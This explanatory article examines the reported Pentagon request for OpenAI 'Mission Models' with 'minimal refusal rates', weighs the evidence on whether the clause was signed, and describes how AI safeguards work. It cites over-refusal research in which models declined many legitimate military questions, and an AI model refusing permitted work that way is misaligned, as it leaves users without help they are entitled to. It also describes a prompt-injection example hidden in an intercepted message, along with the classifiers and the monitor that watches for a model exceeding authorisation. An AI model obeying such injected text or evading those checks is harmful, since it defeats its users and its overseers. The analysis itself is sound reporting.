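# The Pentagon's Request for an OpenAI Model with "Minimal Refusal Rates"

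## What was reported in September 2026

Contract documents that the US Defense Department released in 2026 describe a class of OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that refuse users' requests as rarely as possible. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* revealed the phrase on 8 September 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the Defense Department both deny that they agreed to it. They say the phrase appeared in a draft and is not in any contract now in force.

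In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon (which has also called itself the Department of War since that year) hired four American AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, to build prototypes for military use. Early in 2026 it set out to run their systems on its classified networks. Anthropic would not sign an agreement without written bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred it from government use, but a federal judge overturned his decision in August. OpenAI did sign. People were therefore already arguing over how far a company may limit a military's use of its AI, and the new papers seemed to show the Pentagon going beyond permission and asking for a model that would hardly ever refuse.

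In the papers, these systems are called "OpenAI Mission Models", and their purpose is to work on "national security problem sets". The papers don't list those problems or specify which requests the models should stop refusing, so readers have to guess, and their guesses differ a good deal.

### How the papers came out

The Intercept, an American investigative news site, got the papers by suing under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request US government records and go to court if an agency withholds them. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the site obtained more than 400 pages on the four companies' contracts, many of them heavily redacted. A companion story published the same day, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, covered the whole set. Under the 2025 agreements, the companies were to brief the Pentagon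 on their models and the risks they foresaw, and to join officials in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as a game. The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faced. The request for fewer refusals takes up one short paragraph of the companion story.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, retold the news for the technology site TechRadar on 13 September. The article's summary line wrongly attributes it to "Leaked Pentagon papers". The government released the papers in the lawsuit, and TechRadar's own topic tags for the article include "Freedom of Information Act". The Turkish technology site Webrazzi made the same mistake a day later in *Pentagon, OpenAI'dan talepleri mümkün olduğunca geri çevirmeyen bir yapay zeka modeli istedi* (2026). The Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网) had correctly described how the papers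 became public on 9 September, in *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026).

The slip matters because a leak raises questions about whether the papers are genuine and who wanted them out. Here Pentagon staff found the pages, blacked out parts of them and cleared the rest for release, so their origin is not in doubt. The dispute is over whether the page with the phrase on it is a contract or a discarded proposal.

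The Intercept sued OpenAI in federal court in 2024 over the use of copyrighted articles to train ChatGPT, and the case was still going on in September 2026. The lawsuit, which both stories disclose, gives the publication a reason to be hard on OpenAI. It has little bearing on whether the phrase is real, since the page came from the Pentagon and OpenAI accepts that the Pentagon proposed the wording. It may have more bearing on The Intercept's inferences about the phrase. For instance, The Intercept asserts, without citing anyone, that a model meant to help with spying, targeting and killing would need much looser safeguards to be useful to any military. That could well be true, but the released pages do not establish that Mission Models were for those tasks.

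### What it means for a model to refuse

"Model" here means a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to reply to what a user types. The model is the part of the ChatGPT product that writes the answers, and OpenAI can use the same model in other products or train a variant for one customer.

A model refuses when it declines to do all or part of what a user asked. In an example from The Intercept, the consumer version of ChatGPT was asked to help set priorities among targets for drone strikes and replied that it "can't provide a prioritization scheme" for strikes on specific enemy combatants. This single reply doesn't show how often ChatGPT refuses. A partial refusal is harder to spot. If the model had offered general remarks on the laws of war but left out the ranking, a hurried reader could have mistaken that for an answer.

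Refusals, usage policies and the law are separate, though press accounts tend to conflate them. A refusal is something the model does, while a usage policy is the supplier's written rules on what customers may do with its models. When OpenAI won its Pentagon award in June 2025, an OpenAI official said in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) that every use had to fit the company's policies, which "prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons". A customer who breaks such a rule may lose the service if somebody notices the breach, but the rule does not by itself stop the model from answering. The law binds the Pentagon whatever OpenAI writes in its policies and however the model replies.

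Any of these limits can rule out a task that another allows. Ranking enemy combatants for a drone strike can be lawful for a US officer in an armed conflict, but OpenAI's policy, as the official described it in 2025, seems to rule it out, and the consumer ChatGPT declined to do it. If an intelligence analyst pastes in a table of phone locations and asks which numbers were near a certain building every Friday, a model would probably treat this as ordinary data analysis and answer. But if the phones belong to Americans and the analyst has no authority to track them, the work may well be illegal, and the model could not detect that from the table.

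A model can still refuse requests that its supplier's contract allows. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had accepted a clause allowing the Pentagon "all lawful uses" but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with the standard guardrails in place. According to Semafor, Google and xAI had accepted the clause earlier and had also removed some of the restrictions in the models themselves.

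The Intercept's main story also blurs the distinction between what a model refuses to do and what its maker's policy forbids. It gives ChatGPT's reply about airstrikes and, in the next sentence, turns to the companies' bans on using their models to develop weapons of mass destruction, as if the two were the same kind of thing. The disputed clause concerns only the model's behaviour. It would not have changed OpenAI's usage policy, and it could not have changed the law. A contract could promise a model that almost never refuses and still forbid certain uses, so OpenAI's published red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance among other things, do not prove that the phrase was absent from the signed text.

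### Refusals that the rules do not call for

Models sometimes refuse requests that the rules in force permit, a mistake called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing over-refusal, gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill a python process". The user wants to stop a program written in the Python language, but the wording resembles a question about killing an animal. According to the paper, training a model to reject more harmful requests can also make it reject more harmless ones that look similar.

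In a military setting, a convoy commander might ask what signs of a buried bomb to look for along a road. The answer would help keep the convoy alive, but a public chatbot might decline because the question is about bombs and how people hide them.

There is some evidence that AI models often refuse legitimate military questions, at least when the questions are picked to provoke refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions by US Army veterans, all of which the researchers regard as legitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of them and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8%. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, and they wanted questions that current models were likely to refuse. The figures therefore don't measure how often models refuse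 soldiers' everyday requests, and the rate must be far lower for tasks such as summarising a maintenance manual.

Whether a refusal counts as a mistake depends on whose rules apply. *Blind Refusal* (2026) points out that the usual tests count a refusal as false only when the request is safe. The paper focuses on people who want help getting around a rule that is unjust, absurd, or imposed by an authority with no right to impose it. By its moral standard, which is broader than the rules in force, a model also fails if it refuses these people without considering whether the rule deserves enforcement.

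What the Pentagon's request means depends heavily on which rules determine when a refusal is correct. Under OpenAI's usage policy as the official described it in 2025, ChatGPT was right to decline to rank airstrike targets. If the only rule is that the use be lawful, the same reply to an officer planning a lawful strike is an over-refusal, and a supplier asked to remove over-refusals would have to remove it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase "minimal refusal rates" was "likely referring to little or no safeguards on the model". A milder reading is that the Pentagon wanted its convoy commanders to get answers. The phrase fits both readings because it doesn't specify any rules.

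### The order of events

- 16 June 2025: The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a prototype agreement with a value of $200 million, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025).
- January to February 2026: The two sides dealt with a third modification of that agreement, P00003, the released text of which contains the disputed phrase, and on 6 February they signed a separate paper accepting a version of it.
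- 27 February 2026: OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on the use of OpenAI's models on classified networks, a few hours after chief executive Sam Altman had told staff that a deal was emerging, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- April 2026: The Intercept sued under FOIA for the contract papers.
- 8 September 2026: The Intercept published its two stories.

Some dates and sums in the coverage need care. The Intercept puts the original deals in July 2025. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, announced all four companies' awards on 14 July, but OpenAI's had come a month earlier. The $200 million is a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 at the time of the award. It used an other transaction agreement, a flexible kind of contract outside the ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon's notice gave July 2026 as the expected end of the work, whereas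 The Intercept writes of a two-year contract. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, shows that a later amendment raised the value by one dollar and moved the end date to June 2027, which explains the difference.

Special models for the military were also publicly known about before September 2026. On the day of the award, OpenAI (2025) offered government customers "Custom models for national security" on a limited basis. Its examples of the Pentagon's planned uses were mild, such as health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence, though the Pentagon also mentioned "warfighting" in its notice of the same award. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how often a custom model would refuse.

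After the February deal, the public had only OpenAI's version of the terms. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company published some paragraphs of the contract, including one that lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It added further language on 2 March after criticism. When The Intercept (2026) asked that month for specific contract language, a company spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier public statements. The lawsuit to obtain the signed text followed in April.

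## The clause, and whether it was ever signed

A contract text containing the phrase "minimal refusal rates" came out in the lawsuit, but the signatures are on a separate document. Knowing how the Pentagon writes and amends such agreements helps in judging whether OpenAI accepted the phrase.

### An agreement that changes by numbered modification

The 2025 agreement is numbered HQ0883-25-9-0012. HQ0883 is the code for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, 25 is the fiscal year, 9 marks an other transaction agreement and 0012 is a serial number. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which has standard clauses for almost anything a contract might cover. Congress lets the Pentagon use other transaction agreements, which are not bound by that regulation, to pay for prototypes, partly to attract companies that don't usually sell to the military.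 For instance, HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as exempt from the government's cost accounting standards and as needing no subcontracting plan.

The two sides write most of the terms themselves, so if they leave out how an AI model should behave, no standard clause covers it. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws and regulations. If she is right, a one-sentence definition in an unpublished amendment can partly serve as a regulation, and few outsiders can check it.

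The Pentagon initially committed only about one percent of the agreement's $200 million ceiling. OpenAI also has a $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, called the Cyber Command agreement the company's largest public payout from the federal government.

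The parties change an agreement like this one by signing a modification, not a new contract. The Pentagon numbers modifications in order and uses the prefix P for those issued by the office that holds the contract, so P00003 is the third. A modification can change one line or rewrite whole sections. Once both sides have signed, the agreement is the original text as amended. If a later modification rewrites a section, that section's earlier wording no longer applies.

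The parties usually sign a short form that identifies the agreement and the modification by number and refers to an attached text. By signing it, they accept whatever is in the attachment. During a negotiation there may be several versions of the attachment, all headed P00003, because the number belongs to the amendment and not to any one draft of it. A signed form that mentions P00003 therefore proves that the parties agreed on some version, but not which one.

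The later end date and one-dollar increase in HigherGov's entry are a little independent evidence that amendments were signed and took effect. Lawyers sometimes include a token sum in an amendment so that each side gives something in return for the change, which may explain the dollar. But the entry's overview, last updated on 31 March 2026, describes the work in only two sentences and doesn't connect these changes to any numbered modification. It provides no evidence about the disputed words.

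### What the clause would have required

The phrase is in the part of P00003's released text that lists what OpenAI had to deliver. One item is the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The text in The Intercept defines Mission Models, in one sentence, as models that OpenAI builds for national security work and that "have minimal refusal rates".

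In the readable text, the Pentagon ordered work on a Mission Model, which it defined in part as a model that hardly ever refuses. It did not order OpenAI to cut refusals by some amount, but the practical effect might have been much the same. If OpenAI had delivered test results for a model that often refused, the Pentagon could have replied that it was not a Mission Model and that OpenAI still owed the work.

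Still, the term would have been hard to enforce. The definition includes no numerical limit, no set of requests to test, and no provision for who counts the refusals. A lawyer could argue that "minimal" means the lowest rate OpenAI's engineers could reach, or the lowest rate compatible with the company's other rules. A Mission Model would give more answers both to the convoy commander who wants to know the signs of a buried bomb and to the officer who wants a list of people to kill, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them.

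The task is also about testing and refining models rather than deploying them. "Refinement" suggests that OpenAI would adjust the models after seeing the test results. A company can build a model under a prototype agreement and test it with the customer without ever deploying it, so even a signed P00003 would not show that soldiers or analysts ever used a model of this kind.

The Pentagon blacked out most of the page around the definition, so readers can't tell whether it never specified the problem sets and the unwanted refusals or specified them in the redacted lines. According to the companion story in The Intercept, later versions of the agreements list additional deliverables, and the government also redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

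P00004, the modification of 27 February that let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models on classified networks, contains the same heading about testing, evaluating and refining Mission Models, but this time the Pentagon redacted everything beneath it. The technology site Unite.AI gives the heading as "ChatGPT Mission Models". The Intercept reports that the heading did not change, and its account is better evidence because it obtained the document and linked to a copy.

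Elsewhere in P00004, OpenAI agreed to place engineers inside the military to help government staff install and use the system, including in "warfighting support settings" such as the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world. A section titled "System Oversight" is entirely redacted. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released on xAI's and Google's equivalent agreements, although it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts. OpenAI has published some of its terms for the February deal, but not its definition of a Mission Model. Either of the hidden sections could contain rules about what the model may decline, but it is also possible that neither does.

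The surviving Mission Models heading matters more than the press coverage suggested. OpenAI says it rejected "that language", meaning the words about refusal rates. It has not claimed to have rejected the Mission Models, and the heading remains in the modification that it undoubtedly signed. OpenAI therefore seems to have agreed to develop special models for national security, as it had publicly offered to do in June 2025. The public doesn't know how the signed agreement defines these models.

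### Why a draft should not have come out

A federal agency normally has 20 working days to decide on a FOIA request, and it can take ten more in unusual circumstances. Agencies often miss the deadline. *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064* (Cox) is a journalist's request for the Pentagon's records on another AI company's award. The reply was due on 7 January 2025, but the estimated completion date was 23 April. Once the deadline has passed, the requester can ask a court to order the release. The remedy can be quite narrow. ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2025), which also names the Pentagon as a defendant, seeks the "immediate release" of a single legal opinion. Like The Intercept's case, that suit went to the federal court for the Southern District of New York.

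The law has nine exemptions that let an agency withhold records or black out parts of them. The government's reasons for its redactions roughly match two of these. Exemption 1 protects properly classified national security information, and Exemption 4 protects companies' trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A judge can overrule the agency, but judges defer to it considerably on security. Department of Justice's *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency* (2026) summarises a dispute in the same court over a two-page list of any security clearances granted to Elon Musk. After the judge ruled, the government asked to redact more of the second page on national security grounds, and in March 2026 the judge agreed.

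Drafts usually fall under Exemption 5, which covers an agency's internal deliberations. The exemption is meant to let officials propose an idea and drop it without having to defend it in public. Courts have also reasoned that the public could mistake a rejected proposal for the government's decision. If OpenAI's account is correct, people made roughly that mistake here.

Exemption 5 doesn't clearly cover a draft contract, though. It applies to records that pass within or between agencies, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that it doesn't extend to exchanges with outsiders who are pursuing their own interests, such as a company negotiating a contract. If The Intercept had asked for the drafts that the Pentagon sent to OpenAI, the government might have had to rely on another exemption to withhold them.

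The Intercept wanted the terms that bound the parties, so it asked only for final, executed documents and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. The Pentagon therefore didn't need an exemption to withhold an early draft of P00003.

### The evidence that OpenAI signed

The best evidence is the form of 6 February 2026, which both OpenAI and the government signed. According to The Intercept, it indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has publicly disputed the signatures or the date. A third modification therefore almost certainly took effect, but it is unclear whether the text released as P00003 is the text they signed.

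The terms of the FOIA request support the same conclusion. Pentagon staff looked for executed documents, chose this one, decided line by line what to hide and cleared the rest. They read the page closely enough to black out most of it, so they had some chance to notice if it was a draft. But someone reviewing a text for classified details may not know what the parties finally agreed, and would not be looking for signs of an unfinished negotiation.

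The Intercept points out that none of the released documents is marked as a draft. This is weak evidence that they are final, because many negotiators exchange clean copies of the text they hope the other side will sign. Such a copy differs from the final version only in the words still in dispute.

Before publishing, The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the suit whether the document with the clause was part of the final agreement. The lawyer confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. A government lawyer in a FOIA case gets the records from the agency, so this lawyer probably answered by checking what the Pentagon had sent or by asking the staff who had sent it. If those staff had picked out the wrong file, the lawyer's first answer would have repeated their mistake.

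The number of documents isn't clear either. In its main story, The Intercept places the clause in P00003 and treats the signed form as a separate paper. In the companion story, it writes that "two documents" indicate the Pentagon's request for fewer refusals, and that the Pentagon and OpenAI called both draft material released in error. The Intercept doesn't say whether the second document is the signed form or another copy of the clause. If it is the signed form, that description can't be right, since a form signed by both parties isn't a draft. If it is another copy of the clause, the Pentagon released the wrong text twice.

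### The denials

A few hours after giving the confirmation, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard it because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. By then, the site had contacted OpenAI for comment. The timing could mean that OpenAI complained and the government changed its story. It would also fit if the document really was wrong, because OpenAI had its own copy of whatever it signed and was better placed than anyone in the FOIA office to spot the difference.

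Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, then contacted The Intercept. He suggested there "might be some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the FOIA release and the executed contract. He thought the document might be a draft, but he wasn't sure what it was or why the Pentagon had reversed itself. He promised a full account of how FOIA officers had selected the document, how the department had cleared it and how its lawyers had come to confirm it. He also said he would look into sharing the correct version, but then he stopped replying. His remarks are poor evidence for either side, because he evidently didn't know the answer.

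Days later the Justice Department lawyer was more definite, writing that the document "was not the final version of that document" and that the "correct document" would follow, though there was no "definitive timeline". This is better evidence than the first confirmation because the lawyer had by then been caught in one mistake and had reason to check. The lawyer was also writing to an opponent in a live lawsuit, about a record that the judge could order the Pentagon to hand over.

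OpenAI's denial is the most sweeping. "OpenAI has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates,'" its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept. Evans said the document "appears to be an earlier draft" that the Pentagon proposed before OpenAI had commented on it. He said OpenAI rejected the wording, the Pentagon agreed to remove it, and the signed agreement doesn't include it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but Evans described specific events that the signed agreement and related correspondence could disprove.

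The Pentagon's statement is more limited. Its spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". This covers every contract active at the time, including the Cyber Command agreement. HigherGov gives that agreement's end date as 15 October 2026, so it was still running in September. But the statement leaves open whether the phrase was in force in February and later dropped.

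The contract that was "active" in September 2026 had probably been amended at least once since P00004, and so at least twice since P00003. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in early March that the two sides were adding protections against surveillance to the agreement they had just made. Altman said that supplying intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would take "a follow-on modification".

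OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the phrase "minimal refusal rates" is absent, but neither has said that the signed definition doesn't mention refusals at all. If the lawyers had changed the phrase to "low rates of unnecessary refusal", both denials would still be true, and the Pentagon would have obtained a good part of what it wanted. There is no evidence that they did this, but outsiders can't rule it out because of the redaction in P00004.

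### Three accounts of what happened

The evidence leaves three possibilities. The Pentagon may have released an unsigned draft by mistake. OpenAI may have signed the phrase on 6 February and replaced it three weeks later through P00004. Or OpenAI may have signed it, and the phrase may still be in force.

| Evidence | Draft released by mistake | Signed, then replaced | Signed and still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
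| Form of 6 February accepting P00003 | Fits if the signers had a different text attached | Fits | Fits |
| FOIA request that excluded drafts | Requires an error by Pentagon staff | Fits | Fits |
| Justice Department's first confirmation | Requires the same error to have misled the lawyer | Fits | Fits |
| Justice Department's later statement that this was "not the final version" | Fits | Fits badly | Conflicts |
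| OpenAI's "never agreed" | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Pentagon's denial about "any active" contract | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |

A mistaken release seems the most likely of the three. Contract offices often keep drafts and final texts in the same folder, so someone could have pulled an early P00003 and labelled it as the executed one. The reviewers who redacted it, the officials who cleared it and the lawyer who vouched for it would then have had little reason to doubt the label. The release ran to more than 400 pages on four companies, so one wrong attachment could easily have been included.

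OpenAI's other dealings with the Pentagon at the time slightly support this account. Semafor reported that the company kept ChatGPT's standard guardrails even after accepting the clause on all lawful uses, so it might well have struck out a promise of minimal refusals in another deal. But the Mission Models were separate from the ordinary ChatGPT and may have been intended specifically to behave differently.

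OpenAI may have signed a contract containing the phrase and later had the phrase removed. This explanation fits the 6 February form as written, without assuming a mistake by the FOIA office, and it would explain why Bliss spoke only of active contracts. The timing also fits, because the parties revisited the terms in late February, when the industry was watching the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to fix the wording of its own contract.

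However, it requires OpenAI's statement to be false. OpenAI would have been bound by the phrase for three weeks, which contradicts its claim that it "never agreed". The contradiction remains even if "the final executed agreement" meant the deal of 27 February and OpenAI rejected the wording during those later talks, because that would explain only the claim that the wording is not in the final agreement. The Justice Department's second statement is also a problem, because the lawyer called the released text a non-final version of "that document", which most naturally means a draft of P00003 itself, not a signed amendment that a later one superseded.

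A more innocent possibility is that somebody at OpenAI signed the form without noticing the phrase in the attachment, and the company objected only afterwards. In that case, Evans could have sincerely described a rejection that came too late. Nothing in the released papers directly supports this, but large organisations sign things that not everyone has read, so this account remains possible.

Bliss's use of the word "active" is only weak evidence that an earlier clause containing the phrase was replaced. A spokesperson who knew that OpenAI had never signed the phrase might have said so, but press officers often say only what they can check quickly, and the text now in force is easier to check than the history of every amendment.

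The phrase could still be in force, but only if the hidden paragraph of P00004 or some later amendment repeats it or leaves it standing, and both OpenAI and the Pentagon are wrong about a contract they can look up. The unredacted heading and the blacked-out text beneath it are consistent with this, but equally consistent with a definition that never mentions refusals. The Pentagon left the definition readable in P00003 and hid the corresponding text in P00004, which could mean that the text had changed or merely that a different person did the redacting.

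In all of these accounts, the Pentagon wanted the phrase. OpenAI says the department proposed it and OpenAI refused, and the Pentagon has not denied proposing it. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the Pentagon requested the phrase than that OpenAI agreed to it. The Intercept's headline, which says only that the Pentagon "asked", is accurate even if the document was a draft.

### The document that would settle it

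The signed text of P00003 would show whether the clause was a real commitment or was released by mistake. When The Intercept published its stories on 8 September, the Pentagon had promised that text but not delivered it, and later coverage doesn't appear to report that it arrived. OpenAI didn't provide the full contract either. It had published selected paragraphs of the February agreement when critics doubted its account of the red lines, so it can evidently release contract language in some circumstances. OpenAI may need the Pentagon's permission to publish the one-sentence definition of a Mission Model, but neither party has said whether it does.

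The promised signed copy of P00003 might not settle the matter. If the Pentagon blacks out the definition, as it did with the corresponding part of P00004, readers will again have only the two parties' word that the phrase is missing. The Intercept could then ask the judge to read the passage in private and decide whether the Pentagon may withhold it. Agencies in FOIA suits also commonly file sworn declarations about how they searched for records and why they withheld some. A declaration explaining how an unsigned P00003 ended up in the release would be much stronger evidence than an unsworn statement to a reporter, because the official who signed the declaration could face penalties for lying.

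## Where refusals come from and how suppliers lower them

A deployed AI system can block a request at several points, so a supplier has several ways to reduce refusals. OpenAI's safeguards, which it calls its safety stack, include the model's training, separate programs that check requests and answers, limits on particular accounts, and staff who investigate suspicious use.

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to summarize an intercepted message in which one man tells another where and how they will bomb a market. The request is lawful and useful, but the message is full of content that public chatbots are trained to treat with caution. OpenAI has described its layers of safeguards mainly for its public products, and those on a classified network may differ.

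### The written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions at five levels of authority. Root rules rank highest, and not even OpenAI can override them in a conversation. System rules are second, and OpenAI can change them through messages it adds to a conversation. Instructions from developers (the customers who build services on the models) are third, followed by instructions from users and then guidelines, which even a hint from the context can override.

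These details come from the October 2025 version of the document. OpenAI has revised it at least twice since, most recently in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes about teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, but none to what adults may ask about weapons or violence.

Under these rules, the analyst should get the summary. The model may summarise, translate or classify text that the user supplies, even text it would refuse to write. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the text can do little extra harm with a shorter version of it.

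The exception covers only what is already in the user's text, so the model should not supply missing steps or correct the instructions. An analyst who asks whether the bomb would work, and what the plotters still need to buy, is asking for help the exception doesn't cover. The police could use the answer to decide which shops to watch, but OpenAI allows no exception for a good cause here, and its rule against detailed help with weapons is a root rule.

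A model may also refuse because of the purpose a user states. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, and the model should calculate it because the formula is in school textbooks. If the user says they want to build the bomb and buy enough explosive for it, the model should refuse. That is sensible for the public, but soldiers have violent purposes that are legal. An army engineer who explains that a charge is for destroying a bridge could be refused more often than one who gives no reason. OpenAI's rule is about illicit purposes, which the engineer's is not, but the model can't verify what the engineer says.

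When a refusal comes from training, the user sees a sentence or two declining the request, often with an offer of other help. To remove such refusals on subjects covered by root rules, OpenAI would have to train a model on different rules. Telling the ordinary model that its users are soldiers should not be enough, at least if the model follows the Model Spec as written. But OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models don't yet fully match the document, partly because training can't cover every situation.

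### Standing instructions

A developer can attach standing instructions to every conversation. For the analyst's service, the developer might say that users are cleared staff who read violent material every day, which would make the model less likely to mistake the analyst for someone plotting violence. Standing instructions can also cause refusals. If the developer of a service for purchasing clerks told the model to decline anything unrelated to purchasing, an analyst who opened the service by mistake would be refused. The analyst probably wouldn't see the instruction that caused the refusal, because OpenAI wants its models to keep such text private by default.

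Standing instructions are the easiest layer to change, because they can be rewritten without retraining the model and the new behaviour starts with the next conversation. But they can only change what OpenAI has left open to developers. They could remove a default caution about legal or medical advice, for example, but they should not get the model to answer the question about the missing bomb parts.

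The intercepted message could also contain instructions for the model. A plotter who suspects that an AI system reads his mail might add a line telling it to describe the message as a chat about football. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Under OpenAI's rules, quoted text and documents have no authority by default, so the model should treat the line as information and not obey it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests, the company's September 2026 model withstood 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside material, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor.

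A model that ignores the plotter's hidden instruction is, in a sense, refusing, and the Pentagon surely wants it to keep doing so. The Intercept describes the request as seeking fewer refusals of the Pentagon's own commands. A supplier would have to reduce those refusals without weakening the model's resistance to hidden instructions, since a model trained to comply with almost anything could become easier for an enemy to steer. OpenAI's results don't show whether this would happen, because Astra's training made it more resistant to both harmful requests and hidden instructions.

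### Checks outside the model

A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and can block them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection against cyber abuse: the model's learned refusals, classifiers, and later detection of misuse. For GPT-5.6, the previous generation, OpenAI had already added classifiers that work on activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. These may detect a forbidden subject that the user has disguised in the wording.

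OpenAI has published more about its classifiers for hacking and biology than about any for bombs, so it is hard to tell whether the market plot would trigger one. A message about breaking into a power company's network would be more likely to. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The analyst might mistake such an interruption for a software fault, whereas a refusal by the model comes as a reply.

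Astra also has a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as going beyond what the user authorised. It runs whenever the model uses tools, for instance to search a database or run code. It would run when an agent fetched related intercepts from an archive, but not when the model only summarised pasted text. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before continuing. In software that connects to the model directly, the task stops.

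OpenAI could supply a model that met the Mission Models definition and still block many of its answers with classifiers. Either kind of refusal would interrupt an analyst's work, so a customer that wanted fewer interruptions would presumably want changes to the classifiers too. The supplier could make them less sensitive, limit them to fewer subjects or switch some off for that customer. It can make these changes without retraining the model and reverse them just as easily.

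### Account permissions and later review

The model usually can't identify who is typing. Account permissions partly solve this, because the supplier can check the customer beforehand and then handle the same request differently depending on the account. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can adjust which requests the model refuses. OpenAI uses this to make Astra more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk. It also applies stricter rules on some subjects to users it believes are under 18.

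OpenAI has described Astra's adjustable boundary only as a way to increase refusals. A supplier could presumably train a similar adjustment to reduce them, so that the analyst's account would get an answer about the missing parts and an unknown member of the public would not. "Minimal refusal rates" could then mean a setting on a shared model, though the phrase "OpenAI Mission Models" suggests that the Pentagon had separate models in mind.

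Unlike the other layers, later review can't stop a summary that the analyst already has. Staff or automated systems look for patterns of misuse, and the supplier may restrict or close the account. The analyst sees nothing unless that happens. On a classified network, the reviewers would need clearances, and who they work for depends on the contract.

A customer could get a model that hardly ever refuses and still accept thorough review of how its staff use it. This seems a reasonable trade for the analyst's work, because a supervisor can check a questionable summary the next day. It is a worse trade for requests that can do harm within minutes, such as a request for a list of targets. The arrangement also depends on reviewers being willing to act against their colleagues.

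### Partial answers in place of flat refusals

OpenAI changed how it trains refusals when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Until then, it had mostly taught its models either to answer in full or to decline, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that small differences in wording could change the result. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical figures on igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording.

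OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 to base its responses more on what an answer would let someone do. It learned to answer fully, refuse with reasons and alternatives, or give a "safe completion", which offers general help but leaves out the dangerous detail. For example, if a user asks how car thieves operate, it may give an overview of well-known methods. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, it should still refuse to give even general information that OpenAI would otherwise allow.

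The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request and OpenAI's written policy on the subject, reasons about the policy and answers. The researchers then remove the policy from the example and train the new model on the remaining request, reasoning and answer, so it learns to apply the policy from memory. Another model checks the examples and discards unsafe answers.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The score for each answer is

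r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it complies with the policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the analyst asks what the plotters still need. With invented numbers, a complete technical answer might get 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, and so 0 overall. A flat refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, or 0.1 overall. An answer that explained in general terms how investigators assess such a plot might get 0.6 and 1, which makes 0.6. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation, but the model also has little to gain from a bare "no".

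Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. They compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and compared o3 with GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on requests that could serve good or bad ends and by 10 points on malicious requests. Of the answers about dangerous biology that graders judged unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's and 42.7% of o3's carried a moderate or high risk of harm.

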